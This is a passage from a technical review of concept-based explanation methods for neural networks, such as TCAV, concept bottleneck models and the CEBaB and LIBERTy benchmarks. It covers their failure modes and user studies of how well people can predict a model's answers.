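| Version | CAV for red | CAV for triangle | Cosine similarity | Sensitivity to "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| E2 | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.32, 0.95) | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| E3 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0.71 |

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In E2, every image has a positive sensitivity to "red", so the TCAV score is 1, although the network ignores colour. In E3, no set of examples from the data could separate the two concepts.

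The trained networks showed the same pattern, although the similarity in E2 was small. For "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles scored high across several layers in E1, but red also scored high in E2. Nicolson and colleagues call the red score misleading because the network detected the striped triangles in all 2,374 test images that contained them, so it was unlikely to be using colour.

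That argument has the same weakness as the removal test on captions, because red might still raise the logit when it is present. Recolouring red triangles green would show whether it does, and this is easy in E2 because green triangles are ordinary images there.

Concepts that exclude each other also become entangled, but their CAVs have negative cosine similarities. An object can have only one colour, so the CAV for red also partly represents "not green" and "not blue". If three colours are equally common and each has its own activation, the mean-difference CAVs have a cosine similarity of −0.5. With six colours it is −0.2, which fits Nicolson and colleagues' finding that these negative similarities were weaker in the standard version. A class can therefore score low for blue simply because it depends on red.

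Natural images contain such links too. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) found very similar CAVs for "high cheekbones", "smiling" and "mouth slightly open" in a data set of celebrity faces. It trains the CAVs with an added penalty that pushes them towards right angles to each other. If the penalty is too strong, the CAVs become arbitrary directions that no longer represent their concepts.

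In Rane and colleagues' simulated images, a linear probe assigned more false importance to irrelevant concepts when they were more correlated with influential ones. This importance rose 8- to 12-fold as the correlation increased from 0 to 0.6, while ICON's estimates barely changed.

Nicolson and colleagues warn that a high score for one concept may come from a related concept. To detect this entanglement, they recommend calculating the cosine similarities between the CAVs of related concepts and checking whether they make sense. The similarities show which scores to doubt, but not which of two entangled concepts the network uses.

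### Stripes on the left

In a convolutional network, a layer's activations usually form a grid that roughly preserves the layout of the image, with a list of activations for each position. A CAV also has a list of numbers for each position, so it can represent where a concept appears as well as what it looks like.

Suppose one activation detects stripes on the left and another detects them on the right. If all the concept examples have stripes on the left, the CAV is (1, 0). A class that depends on stripes on the right has the gradient (0, 1), so its sensitivity to "stripes" is zero. With examples from both sides, the CAV is (0.71, 0.71) and the sensitivity is positive.

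Nicolson and colleagues tested this with a version of Elements that has classes such as "striped triangles on the left". They made separate CAVs for stripes and triangles on each side. For this class, the left-side CAVs scored high, while the scores of the right-side CAVs often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. The dependence on position is useful here because it correctly shows that the network treats the two sides differently, but it is misleading when the analyst doesn't know that the concept examples mostly show the concept on one side.

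The recommended check is to map the norm of the CAV's entries at each position. Positions with norms near zero contribute almost nothing to the concept sensitivity. Single CAVs often have uneven maps by chance, but these differences cancel out over many runs if the examples are balanced. This check doesn't work for transformers, which organise their activations differently. In a transformer trained on Elements, the scores still differed between left and right, but much less.

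### The checks applied to a melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues also tried their recommendations on a network that detects melanoma in photographs of skin. They tested 12 clinical concepts and three possible spurious signals: dark corners, dark borders and rulers.

The scores for many clinical concepts agreed across layers, and irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. But the classifiers behind these CAVs were only 50% to 65% accurate when the comparison set was random images. Using images labelled as lacking the feature instead raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, but CAVs with opposite meanings often became the most similar. For instance, the CAV for regular blood vessels had a positive similarity only with the CAV for irregular blood vessels.

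Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared comparison images caused this, and conclude that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful scores. The low accuracy is the stronger reason for doubt, because the similarity for blood vessels was only 0.11 and both concepts involve vessels. Without these checks, people could easily have taken the plausible scores as evidence that the network reasons like a doctor.

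The classifiers for the spurious signals were 80% to 90% accurate. The map for "dark borders" was strongest at the top of the image, so the researchers randomly flipped the example pictures. Flipping improved the classifiers and produced significant scores at more layers, but the map hardly changed.

The ruler scored above the random CAVs at one layer and below them at another, "layer4.2", so the researchers drew no conclusion. In their work on everyday photographs, they excluded a layer with the same name because a single CAV can score only 0 or 1 there. The conflicting results may therefore be due more to that layer than to the ruler.

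### Accurate classifiers built on meaningless concepts

Researchers also use concept vectors to rebuild classifiers. To make a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, they calculate one score per concept from a trained network's activations, then train a new classifier on those scores alone. The aim is to let people trace each decision to concepts, such as a predicted species to a bird's yellow belly. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested whether high accuracy shows that the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

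When random vectors replaced the concept vectors, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck as the number of vectors grew, both on Elements and on three sets of photographs. Models with real concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random vectors.

The reason is that enough random scores preserve the information in the original activations. For example, scoring activations of 3 and 5 against two meaningless vectors, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), gives 5.8 and −0.6, and a linear step can turn these scores back into 3 and 5. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues also showed that if the activations vary in only $m$ independent directions, about $m$ random vectors can be enough to preserve this information, even in a much larger layer.

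The Elements images allowed a direct test of the concept vectors. The original network was trained on images with several objects, and the new task used images with one object. The concept examples came from four sources. For each source, a trained classifier was compared with a fixed rule that assigns the correct class if the concept scores are right. With 36 classes, guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

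| Concept examples | Similarity to the true direction | Concepts identified correctly | Accuracy of trained classifier | Accuracy of fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task | 0.96 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.97 | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.57 | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 0.47 | 77% | 100% | 21% |

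The trained classifier was perfect every time because it could compensate for bad concept scores, while the fixed rule could not. In the second row, the vectors pointed the right way, so the errors in identifying concepts probably came from a misplaced threshold, which would not affect TCAV because it uses only the direction. In the last row, the similarity of 0.47 corresponds to an angle of about 62 degrees from the true direction. This is more worrying for TCAV, because analysts often take concept pictures from an image search or another data set.

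Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a check that needs no concept labels for the task images. The analyst trains a classifier to distinguish the concept examples from the task images. The more easily the classifier separates them, the less likely the concept vectors are to work on the task. This measure correlated with the loss of accuracy in identifying concepts at more than 0.9 on Elements and more than 0.85 on bird photographs.

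People can also deliberately manipulate the concept examples. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge made small changes to the example pictures without changing the network. These changes could hide the importance of stripes for zebras or make corgis appear important for honeycombs.

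## Restaurant reviews with one aspect rewritten

A program can recolour a bar or blend in a texture without changing the rest of the picture. A complaint about the service in a restaurant review is harder to isolate. It may take up one word or half the text, or only be implied, and deleting it can leave a sentence that no longer makes sense. But people can rewrite a review so that only one aspect of the meal changes, and researchers have used such reviews to test concept explanations of language models.

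### TCAV on text

To use TCAV on a language model, the analyst defines the concept with texts instead of pictures. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) uses hand-picked texts to represent explicit and implicit racism related to COVID-19, and measures how sensitive abusive-language classifiers are to each.

The analyst also has to choose which activations to use, because a language model computes a list of them for each word or word fragment and TCAV needs a single list per text. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023) uses the list for a marker at the start of the text, which is also the list the classifier computes its answer from. The other steps are the same as for images.

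The 2022 study of racism and *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022), which examines how a toxicity classifier uses sentiment, instead compute the CAV by averaging the activations of the concept texts. They don't subtract an average for other texts, so the vector also includes whatever all texts have in common. Suppose the first activation is about 5 for every text, and the concept adds 1 to the second. The average is (5, 1), or (0.98, 0.20) when scaled to length 1. If the gradient of the logit is (0.1, −0.3), the concept lowers the logit, but the computed sensitivity is +0.04 and the TCAV score is 1. The vector for random texts, (1, 0), also scores 1, so a significance test that compares the two would find no effect.

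*Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) scores a concept by counting the inputs for which the model is more sensitive to that concept than to a random one. In the example, the model's sensitivity is 0.04 to the concept and 0.1 to the random one for every text, so the score would be 0, which correctly indicates that the concept counts against the class.

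### 2,299 reviews and their rewritten versions

Removing the caption from a photograph leaves an ordinary photograph to compare it with. For a review, the ideal comparison is the text the same diner would have written if, say, the waiter had been friendly and nothing else had changed. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* that nobody observes this text, so a rewritten review can only approximate it.

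In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) collected such approximations on a large scale. They started with 2,299 reviews from OpenTable, a restaurant booking site, and asked crowd workers to change one of four aspects: food, service, ambiance or noise. Each edit had to make the aspect positive, make it negative, or hide the diner's opinion of it, without changing anything else. Five workers then labelled the aspects of each text as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars.

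For 99% of the edits, at least three of the five labels matched the goal. The finished data set has 15,089 texts. About 9,800 pairs of texts come from the same original and differ in the label of only one aspect.

These labels don't guarantee that an edit changed nothing else. In one pair of edits of the same original, the edit meant to make the ambiance negative reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!", and the edit meant to hide the diner's opinion of the ambiance reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The two texts express opposite opinions of the whole visit, and the workers rated the first one star and the second five. This pair is unusual, since texts with a negative opinion of the ambiance average only 0.91 stars less than their counterparts with no opinion of it. Abraham and colleagues also had 176 cases in which two edits shared an original and a goal, and in most of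 them the two ratings were within one star of each other.

They trained four language models to predict the star rating: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text word by word. The training set had 1,755 reviews, with only one version of each, so the models could not learn the effect of an edit by comparing versions. The table shows how much the rating changes on average when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

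| Aspect | Workers' ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Changing what a review says about service affects BERT more than it affects human readers. An explanation of BERT should reflect this larger effect, because the ground truth is the effect on the model, not on human readers.

### One pair in numbers

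A toy example from the CEBaB paper reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." In the edited version the waiter is friendly. Suppose a model gives the two texts these probabilities, and an explanation method estimates the difference without access to the edited text:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude waiter | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
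| Friendly waiter | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| True effect | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.25 | −0.12 | +0.45 |
| Estimated effect | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.10 | +0.30 |

The true effect is the causal concept effect for a single text: the probabilities for the edited version minus those for the original.

Abraham and colleagues compared each estimate $e$ with the true effect $t$ in three ways:

- The cosine distance, $1 - \cos(t, e)$, compares only the directions. It is 0 if they are the same, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Here it is 0.003.
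- The norm difference, $\big|\,\lVert t\rVert - \lVert e\rVert\,\big|$, compares only the lengths. Here they are 0.53 and 0.35, so the difference is 0.18.
- The L2 distance, $\lVert t - e\rVert$, depends on both direction and length. Here it is also 0.18.

This estimate has almost exactly the right direction but is a third too small.

### Turning a slope into a forecast

TCAV does not produce such an estimate, because its score is the share of inputs with positive concept sensitivity, and each sensitivity is a slope. Abraham and colleagues therefore used the sensitivities themselves, one for each star rating. They then applied the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) to keep each value between −1 and 1, as a difference between two probabilities must be.

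The tanh output still isn't a change in probability. If all five logits have a sensitivity of 0.5, moving along the CAV raises them equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but applying tanh to the sensitivities gives five "changes" of +0.46. The sensitivity is also only a slope, so it doesn't measure how far the activations move when the rewritten review makes the waiter friendly.

The choice of concept examples caused another problem. The linear classifier separated reviews that mention an aspect, favourably or not, from reviews that don't, so the CAV represents "mentions the service" and not "good service". If a review doesn't mention the service, adding praise would usually raise the predicted rating and adding a complaint would usually lower it. This version of TCAV gives the same output for both edits because its input doesn't include whether the edit is meant to add praise or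 a complaint. If the two true effects are exact opposites and the cosine distance between TCAV's output and one of them is 0.4, the distance to the other is 1.6. The average is 1, the same as for random guesses.

### TCAV beside the other methods

The baseline looks for a similar real review. For the lobster example, a classifier predicts the review's aspect labels, and the baseline then picks a review with good food, good ambiance, good service and no mention of noise. It subtracts the model's output for the original review from the model's output for the chosen one. The baseline doesn't need access to the model's activations.

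Three of the other methods also work without concept vectors. S-Learner fits a simple model that predicts the language model's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label. CONEXP subtracts the average output for reviews with one label from the average for reviews with another. CausaLM trains a second version of the language model that lacks information about the aspect.

INLP and ConceptSHAP use linear directions in the activations. INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier for the aspect and removes the directions it finds, then runs the rest of the model on what is left. ConceptSHAP divides credit for the prediction among the concept vectors.

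These are the errors for BERT with five star ratings, where lower is better:

| Method | Uses the goal of the edit | Cosine distance | Norm difference | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar real review | yes | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | yes | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| CONEXP | yes | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| INLP | no | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | no | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | no | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
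| ConceptSHAP | no | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guesses | no | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Using a similar real review worked best overall, although INLP had a slightly lower cosine distance and S-Learner had a lower L2 distance. TCAV's cosine distance was no better than chance here. It stayed between 0.99 and 1.02 for all four models, including versions trained to sort reviews into two or three classes.

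TCAV's L2 distance looks respectable, probably because its estimates were close to zero. If an estimate is zero, the L2 distance and the norm difference both equal the length of the true effect. TCAV's two errors were nearly equal in most settings, for example 0.82 and 0.78 in the table. If the estimate for a single pair were at right angles to the true effect, those errors would mean a true effect of length 0.82 and an estimate of length 0.04.

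This would also explain a result that puzzled Abraham and colleagues. TCAV estimated the size of effects fairly well when the models had only two classes, but did worse than random guessing when they had five. With two classes, an edit changes the probabilities much less on average, so an estimate near zero has a smaller error.

### Whether effect sizes are a fair demand

CEBaB is good evidence against using concept sensitivities to predict how a model will respond to a rewritten review. But TCAV was not designed for this. Its score describes a whole class, while Abraham and colleagues compared estimates for each review separately and did not evaluate averages over many reviews.

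The difference in units can't explain the cosine distances, because cosine distance ignores size. A more likely cause is that the CAV doesn't point from bad to good. An analyst could train it to separate reviews of good service from reviews of bad service, and reverse its sign for edits that make the service worse. CEBaB has the labels for this, so the benchmark could have included a version of TCAV that was more likely to do well.

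INLP's results suggest that the slope is also part of the problem. INLP starts from the same kind of linear classifier as TCAV, but it changes the activations and measures the new output. It had the lowest cosine distance for BERT and RoBERTa, but its distance for GPT-2 was 1.00. It can also only estimate what happens when an opinion is removed, a narrower task than predicting a change from bad to good.

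Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, proposed a criterion that does not require an explanation to estimate effect sizes. They call an explanation order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect. For BERT, changing food from negative to positive has the largest effect, followed by service, ambiance and noise. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for these changes would satisfy the criterion, even though they do not give the effects in stars.

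Ordinary TCAV scores could fail even this easier test. If improving any of the four aspects raises the five-star logit for every review, all four concepts should score 1, so the scores can't reproduce the ranking. The sensitivities behind the scores might rank the aspects correctly, but only if the slopes along the different CAVs are comparable. Schnoor and colleagues' smooth score would not solve this problem either, because its recommended form measures how certain the sign of the sensitivity is.

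### Letting language models do the rewriting

Wu and colleagues later achieved much lower errors on CEBaB by training a copy of each language model to predict how the original would respond to an edit. When they trained on the crowd workers' edits, the cosine distance for BERT fell to 0.35 and the norm difference to 0.24. When they used similar real reviews instead, the figures were 0.46 and 0.39. The effects are therefore fairly predictable, and noise in the benchmark alone does not explain TCAV's poor result.

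Gat and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the reviews. The error was 0.30 when the prompt included a few examples, compared with 0.58 when searching for a similar review, averaged over the three distances and five models. They left TCAV out because that search had outperformed it in the original study.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object in *LIBERTy* that CEBaB favours this approach. People and language models both make small edits to a text, so a method can do well by imitating how people edit. The researchers built three data sets in which equations determine what changes. A model predicts workplace violence from interviews with nurses in the first, a disease from patients' descriptions of their symptoms in the second, and job applicants' quality from their personal statements in the third.

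They generated each pair in four steps:

1. Equations with some random noise set the values of seven or eight concepts and the correct answer.
2. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o turns these values into a text of about 300 to 350 words, using a template and invented personal details to add variety.
3. The experimenters change one concept and recalculate everything that depends on it, keeping the same noise.
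4. GPT-4o writes the second text from the new values, with the same template and personal details and no random choice of words.

In the equations for the nurses, being male adds 0.5 to the violence score before rounding. It also adds 0.5 to the value that determines the nurse's department. The departments are ordered from family practice through intensive care and psychiatry to emergency care, and each step up adds another 0.5 to the violence score. In one example, changing a nurse from male to female also moves the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care.

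The true effect of gender in LIBERTy therefore includes everything that follows from gender. An explanation that correctly isolated the model's response to the word "female" could score low because it left out the change of department. CEBaB measures a narrower effect, since its workers had to keep the other aspects fixed.

Thirteen people checked a sample of the texts and found 94% of the intended concept values in them. The figure was only 85% for the job applicants, perhaps because GPT-4o filters socially sensitive details. A missing value weakens the link between the equations and the text, but it doesn't affect the measured difference between the model's outputs for two given texts.

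### How concept vectors did in LIBERTy

Toker and colleagues compared eight explanation methods on five language models. They built concept vectors with TCAV but passed them to ConceptSHAP, so they did not test the TCAV score itself. ConceptSHAP takes a weighted average of how much predictive performance improves when a concept's vector is added to each possible group of the others. They did this for the three models they had fine-tuned. The largest of these has 1.5 billion parameters, so the results do not cover today's large language models.

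The table shows the share of concept pairs that each method ranked correctly, averaged over the same three models. The best method overall searches for similar texts with a language model trained on the task.

| Data | ConceptSHAP with TCAV vectors | Search for similar texts |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Disease | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Job applicants | 0.45 | 0.85 |

A random ranking would get about half the pairs right, for a score of 0.5. ConceptSHAP averaged 0.41 over the nine combinations of model and data set. The score of a single random ranking of seven or eight concepts typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.15, so the shortfall could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the method did better than guessing.

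This test required only a ranking, so differences in units cannot explain a poor result. However, ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept vector contributes to predictive performance, while the ground truth is how much the output changes when the concept changes. A concept could be redundant for accuracy and still affect many outputs.

The vectors may also be unsuitable for some of the concepts. TCAV separates examples with a concept from examples without it, but some concepts, such as a nurse's age, are never absent. Another method, LEACE, removes linear information about a symptom from the activations and runs the model again. Toker and colleagues used it only on the disease data, because only symptoms can sensibly be absent, and it ranked 62% of the pairs correctly. Unsuitable concepts can't account for ConceptSHAP's overall result, though, because ConceptSHAP did worst on the disease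 data.

LIBERTy also reversed the earlier result for rewriting by language models. For explanations of single texts, the average error was 0.55 with rewriting by Google's Gemini and 0.34 with the search for similar texts. Gemini did not have the equations that determine which other details should change. The ranking of methods therefore depends on how a benchmark defines changing one concept. Concept vectors did poorly under both definitions, but neither benchmark tested a CAV for "good service" against "bad service" or a class-level TCAV score.

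*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses edited questions to check a different kind of explanation, the reasons a language model gives for its own answers. It compares each concept's causal effect with how often the model mentions that concept.

Anyone with pairs of texts can also measure a model's response directly, without concept vectors. This works even for GPT-4o, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect. Toker and colleagues added up the absolute changes in its class probabilities and found that changing an applicant's age produced a total shift of 0.36, compared with 0.91 in the equations. They suspect that OpenAI's later training made GPT-4o less sensitive to demographic details. But changing a nurse's race produced a shift of 0.72, more than the 0.48 in the equations, so the reduced sensitivity does not extend to every task.

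## Predicting what the model will answer

Someone can read a correct explanation of a model and still be unable to predict what the model will do with a new input. Schrouff and colleagues tested this with a simulation task for people who work with machine learning.

### Forty pictures that might show a zebra

Of the 110 people who signed up, 78 finished. The number of researchers among them is given as 38 in the paper's main text and 30 in its appendix, and the rest were practitioners. They all saw the same 40 pictures from the internet. For each picture, they said whether they would label it "zebra" themselves and whether they thought "zebra" would be the top answer from Inception, an image classification network that chooses among 1,000 classes. Many of the pictures were awkward cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey, or a zebra with polka dots.

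Everyone got the same background. They could look up the list of classes and some of the training pictures, and they knew that the network recognised 92% of zebra photographs. They also saw three zebra photographs with the network's answers, one of which was wrong. Beyond that, the groups differed:

- 27 people got no explanation.
- 28 people got a global explanation. It consisted of charts for six concepts (animal, stripes, savannah, four legs, horse shape and colour) that showed how much each one contributed across many zebra pictures. A written summary added that the network relied mostly on animals and stripes.
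- 23 people got the global explanation and a local one, which was a chart of the six concept scores for the picture they were judging.

The charts showed integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), which estimates how much a concept changed the predicted probability. No participant saw a TCAV score, so the results don't show whether people can use a score such as 0.8.

| Group | Accuracy | Agreement on own labels | Agreement on the network's answer |
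|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.69 ± 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Global | 0.65 ± 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Global and local | 0.82 ± 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The agreement columns give the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of participants. Kappa is 0 if two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

People with local scores got about five more pictures right out of 40 than people with no explanation, a difference that was significant after a Bonferroni correction. The global group did slightly worse than the group with no explanation (uncorrected p = 0.03), but this difference would not be significant after correcting for three comparisons between groups, which would lower the threshold to 0.017.

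These tests account for variation between people but not between pictures. Everyone judged the same 40 pictures, for one class and one network, so a different set could have produced a different gap.

The groups also differed in expertise, although the paper reports no significant differences in experience. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' average rating of their own expertise with explanation methods was 1.8 ± 0.9 in the group with no explanation and 1.1 ± 0.5 in the group with local scores. A t-test on these figures gives a t statistic of about 3.5, which is clearly significant. This imbalance probably didn't cause the gain, since the group that did best had the least expertise.

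### Where the gain came from

Schrouff and colleagues sorted the pictures by the participants' labels. If at least 80% of participants agreed on "zebra" or "not zebra", that became the picture's label. Ten pictures did not reach 80% agreement and counted as difficult. The network's answer matched the label for 19 of the other 30 pictures and differed for 11.

| Pictures | Number | No explanation | Global | Global and local |
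|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network matched the label | 19 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Difficult | 10 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Network differed from the label | 11 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Most of the gain came from the 19 pictures that the network got right. People without explanations predicted the network's answer correctly for only two thirds of these, although assuming that it would agree with the majority would have given the correct prediction for all 19. They expected the network to fail more often than it did, and local scores mostly corrected this.

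On the 11 pictures that the network got wrong, the gain was 0.06 and not significant. Predicting errors is more useful than predicting correct answers, because it helps people know when not to rely on a model. But 11 pictures is a small sample, and Schrouff and colleagues caution against reading much into the breakdown.

The breakdown also doesn't match the overall figures. If we weight the three rows by the number of pictures, the group with no explanation averages 0.66, not 0.69, and the group with local scores averages 0.78, not 0.82. The gain from local scores hardly changes, from 0.13 to 0.12, but the gap between no explanation and global explanations shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02. This weakens the paper's suggestion that global explanations might have hurt slightly.

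### How a local score can give the answer away

An explanation leaks if people can work out the model's output from it without learning how the model reached that output. The local scores could leak because they came from the network's response to the same picture that participants were judging.

Suppose that the baseline for ICS is a white image, as in Schrouff and colleagues' other work on zebras, and that the network gives it almost no chance of being a zebra. Suppose also that stripes account for a tenth of any rise in probability. Stripes then score about 0.095 if the network is 95% sure that a picture shows a zebra, and about 0.002 if it is 2% sure. The other concepts' scores shrink in the same way, so a chart on which every score is close to zero suggests that the network did not answer "zebra", whichever concepts the chart covers. In the paper's own example, the cross between a zebra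 and a donkey, all the scores were zero and the network did not call it a zebra.

For the last layer of a network with two classes and an undecided baseline, the sign of the ICS can reveal every answer. The squared cosine in the ICS formula is never negative, so unless the CAV is exactly perpendicular to the weights, the score is positive when the network answers "yes" and negative when it answers "no". This holds even for a CAV trained on random pictures, so people could predict every answer from a meaningless concept. The network in the user study had 1,000 classes, so its scores were a less exact guide.

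The instructions suggested this shortcut by telling participants that a positive score meant "zebra" was more likely and a significant negative score meant it was less likely. Participants could therefore have counted positive scores without looking at the picture. Some reported a related strategy of weighting each local score by the concept's global importance and combining the results. Schrouff and colleagues take this as a sign that the two kinds of explanation worked well together. But no group had local scores alone, so we can't tell whether the global ones added anything.

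The higher agreement in the third group is ambiguous for the same reason. Schrouff and colleagues conclude from it that these participants had a more similar understanding of the network, but 23 people would also agree if they all read the answer off the same chart.

Leakage probably doesn't explain everything, because a chart that gave the answer away should have helped just as much on the pictures that the network got wrong, where participants' accuracy was only 0.74. Participants wondered whether the six concepts covered everything the network used, and whether scores near zero meant that it had not answered "zebra". They may have relied on what they saw in the picture when the chart seemed to contradict it. A group that saw the charts without the pictures would have shown how much the charts gave away.

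Predicting the network's answer from a local score also has little practical value, because computing the score requires running the network on the picture, which already gives the answer. A local explanation is useful if people learn something from it that applies to other pictures, and this study did not test that.

The global explanation could not leak in this way because it was the same for all 40 pictures. The comparison between the first two groups is therefore the better test of understanding, and it showed no benefit. Schrouff and colleagues reply that the task was about single pictures, many of them edge cases that even people found hard to label, so it may not have suited global explanations. This defence is reasonable, because knowing that stripes matter in general doesn't help much in deciding whether the network will recognise a distant, half-hidden animal.

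Global explanations were also unlikely to help with the zebra class, since most people would guess that a network recognises zebras by their stripes. Participants would have had more to learn about a class for which the network relied on something unexpected, such as a bias in its training data.

### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

Researchers who study written explanations had already proposed a correction for leakage. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) tests whether a simulator, which can be a person or another model, can predict the output from the explanation alone. If so, the explanation counts as leaking. The method then calculates how much the explanation improves accuracy, separately for leaking and non-leaking cases, and averages the two results:

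$$\mathrm{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(G_{\text{leaking}} + G_{\text{non-leaking}}\right).$$

Each $G$ is the simulator's accuracy with the input and the explanation, minus its accuracy with the input alone. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. On those, accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, while on the other 10 it falls from 60% to 50%. The plain average gain is 35 percentage points, but the adjusted gain is (40 − 10)/2, or 15 points.

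Good explanations can leak, since a good reason for an answer often implies the answer. In two data sets of explanations written by people, about 85% and 97% leaked. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) cautions that the adjustment can fail when leakage is this frequent. If 97% of 1,000 explanations leak, the remaining 30 determine half of the score, so a few lucky or unlucky predictions can change it considerably.

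Another solution is to remove the explanation before the test. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants studied plots of data over time, each with a heatmap meant to show which stretch a simulated AI had based its answer on. They then predicted its answers for plots without heatmaps. The experimenters also varied the heatmaps' overlap with the true region, from 100% down to 55%, to see how much correctness matters to people. The same design would work for concept scores. People could study 20 pictures with their concept-score charts, then predict the network's answers for 20 new pictures without charts.

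*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, the kind of task used with the zebras, from counterfactual simulation. In counterfactual simulation, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for a changed input. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this task to test the reasons language models give for their own answers. People predict the model's answer to a follow-up question, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer.

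Counterfactual simulation suits concept scores particularly well because participants have to predict the effect of changing a concept, which is what a concept score is supposed to describe. A participant could see a photograph that the network had recognised as a zebra, along with a high score for stripes, and predict whether the network would still answer "zebra" if someone blurred the stripes. Participants already know the original answer, so an explanation that reveals it doesn't undermine the test.

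### Language models in place of participants

Studies with people are expensive, so *ConSim* (2025) used language models as simulators to test concept explanations of text classifiers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach with more data sets and more kinds of explanation. The concepts came from methods that find them automatically, not from example sets as in TCAV.

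The simulator first read about the classifier's concepts and, in some versions, saw examples of the classifier's predictions. It then predicted the classifier's answers for new texts without seeing explanations for them, which rules out the leak that affected the zebra study. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%.

On several data sets, simulators who knew only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70%, which required matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Explanations added little to the scores. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described a concept behind "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", and another used "scholarship" and "professor", but the average score was 0.712 with both.

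Poché and colleagues suggest that the simulators mostly classified the texts themselves and hardly needed the explanations. Consistent with this, explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

ConSim had also replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" to block this shortcut. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a new leak. They invented an explanation whose only concept for each class was the name of that class. It contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it beat every real concept method. The concept revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon", so the simulator could go back to classifying the texts itself.

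Three of the four language models did slightly better with explanations, and the fourth did worse. People may use explanations differently from language models, but they can take both shortcuts too, so a study with human participants needs the same precautions.

### Scenes explained by 8, 16 or 32 concepts

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested a different form of explanation on 125 crowd workers. (This Kim is Sunnie Kim, not the first author of the TCAV paper.) They explained a network that recognises scenes by giving each concept a weight and adding up the weights of the concepts in a photograph. In one example from the instructions, the score for "golf course" is

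$$2.61\,\text{grass} - 1.94\,\text{building} + 1.85\,\text{sky} - 1.75\,\text{wall} + 1.03\,\text{person} - 0.87\,\text{road} + 3.71,$$

where each word stands for 1 if the photograph shows that thing and 0 if not. A photograph with only grass and sky scores 8.17. One with a building, sky, a person and a road scores 3.78 for "golf course" and 5.83 for "street", so "street" is the better guess.

Ramaswamy and colleagues chose the weights in these sums to reproduce the network's answers from labels of what each photograph contains, without using the network's activations or gradients. A weight therefore reflects how the concept and the answer are associated in the data. The sums are not TCAV scores, which measure how the output responds to changes inside the network.

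Workers ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph, and the screen updated the scores of four scenes, labelled only with letters. They then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of concepts. The researchers used only photographs for which the formula gives the network's answer, so workers who ticked every concept correctly would always see that answer with the highest score.

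| Explanation | Workers | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
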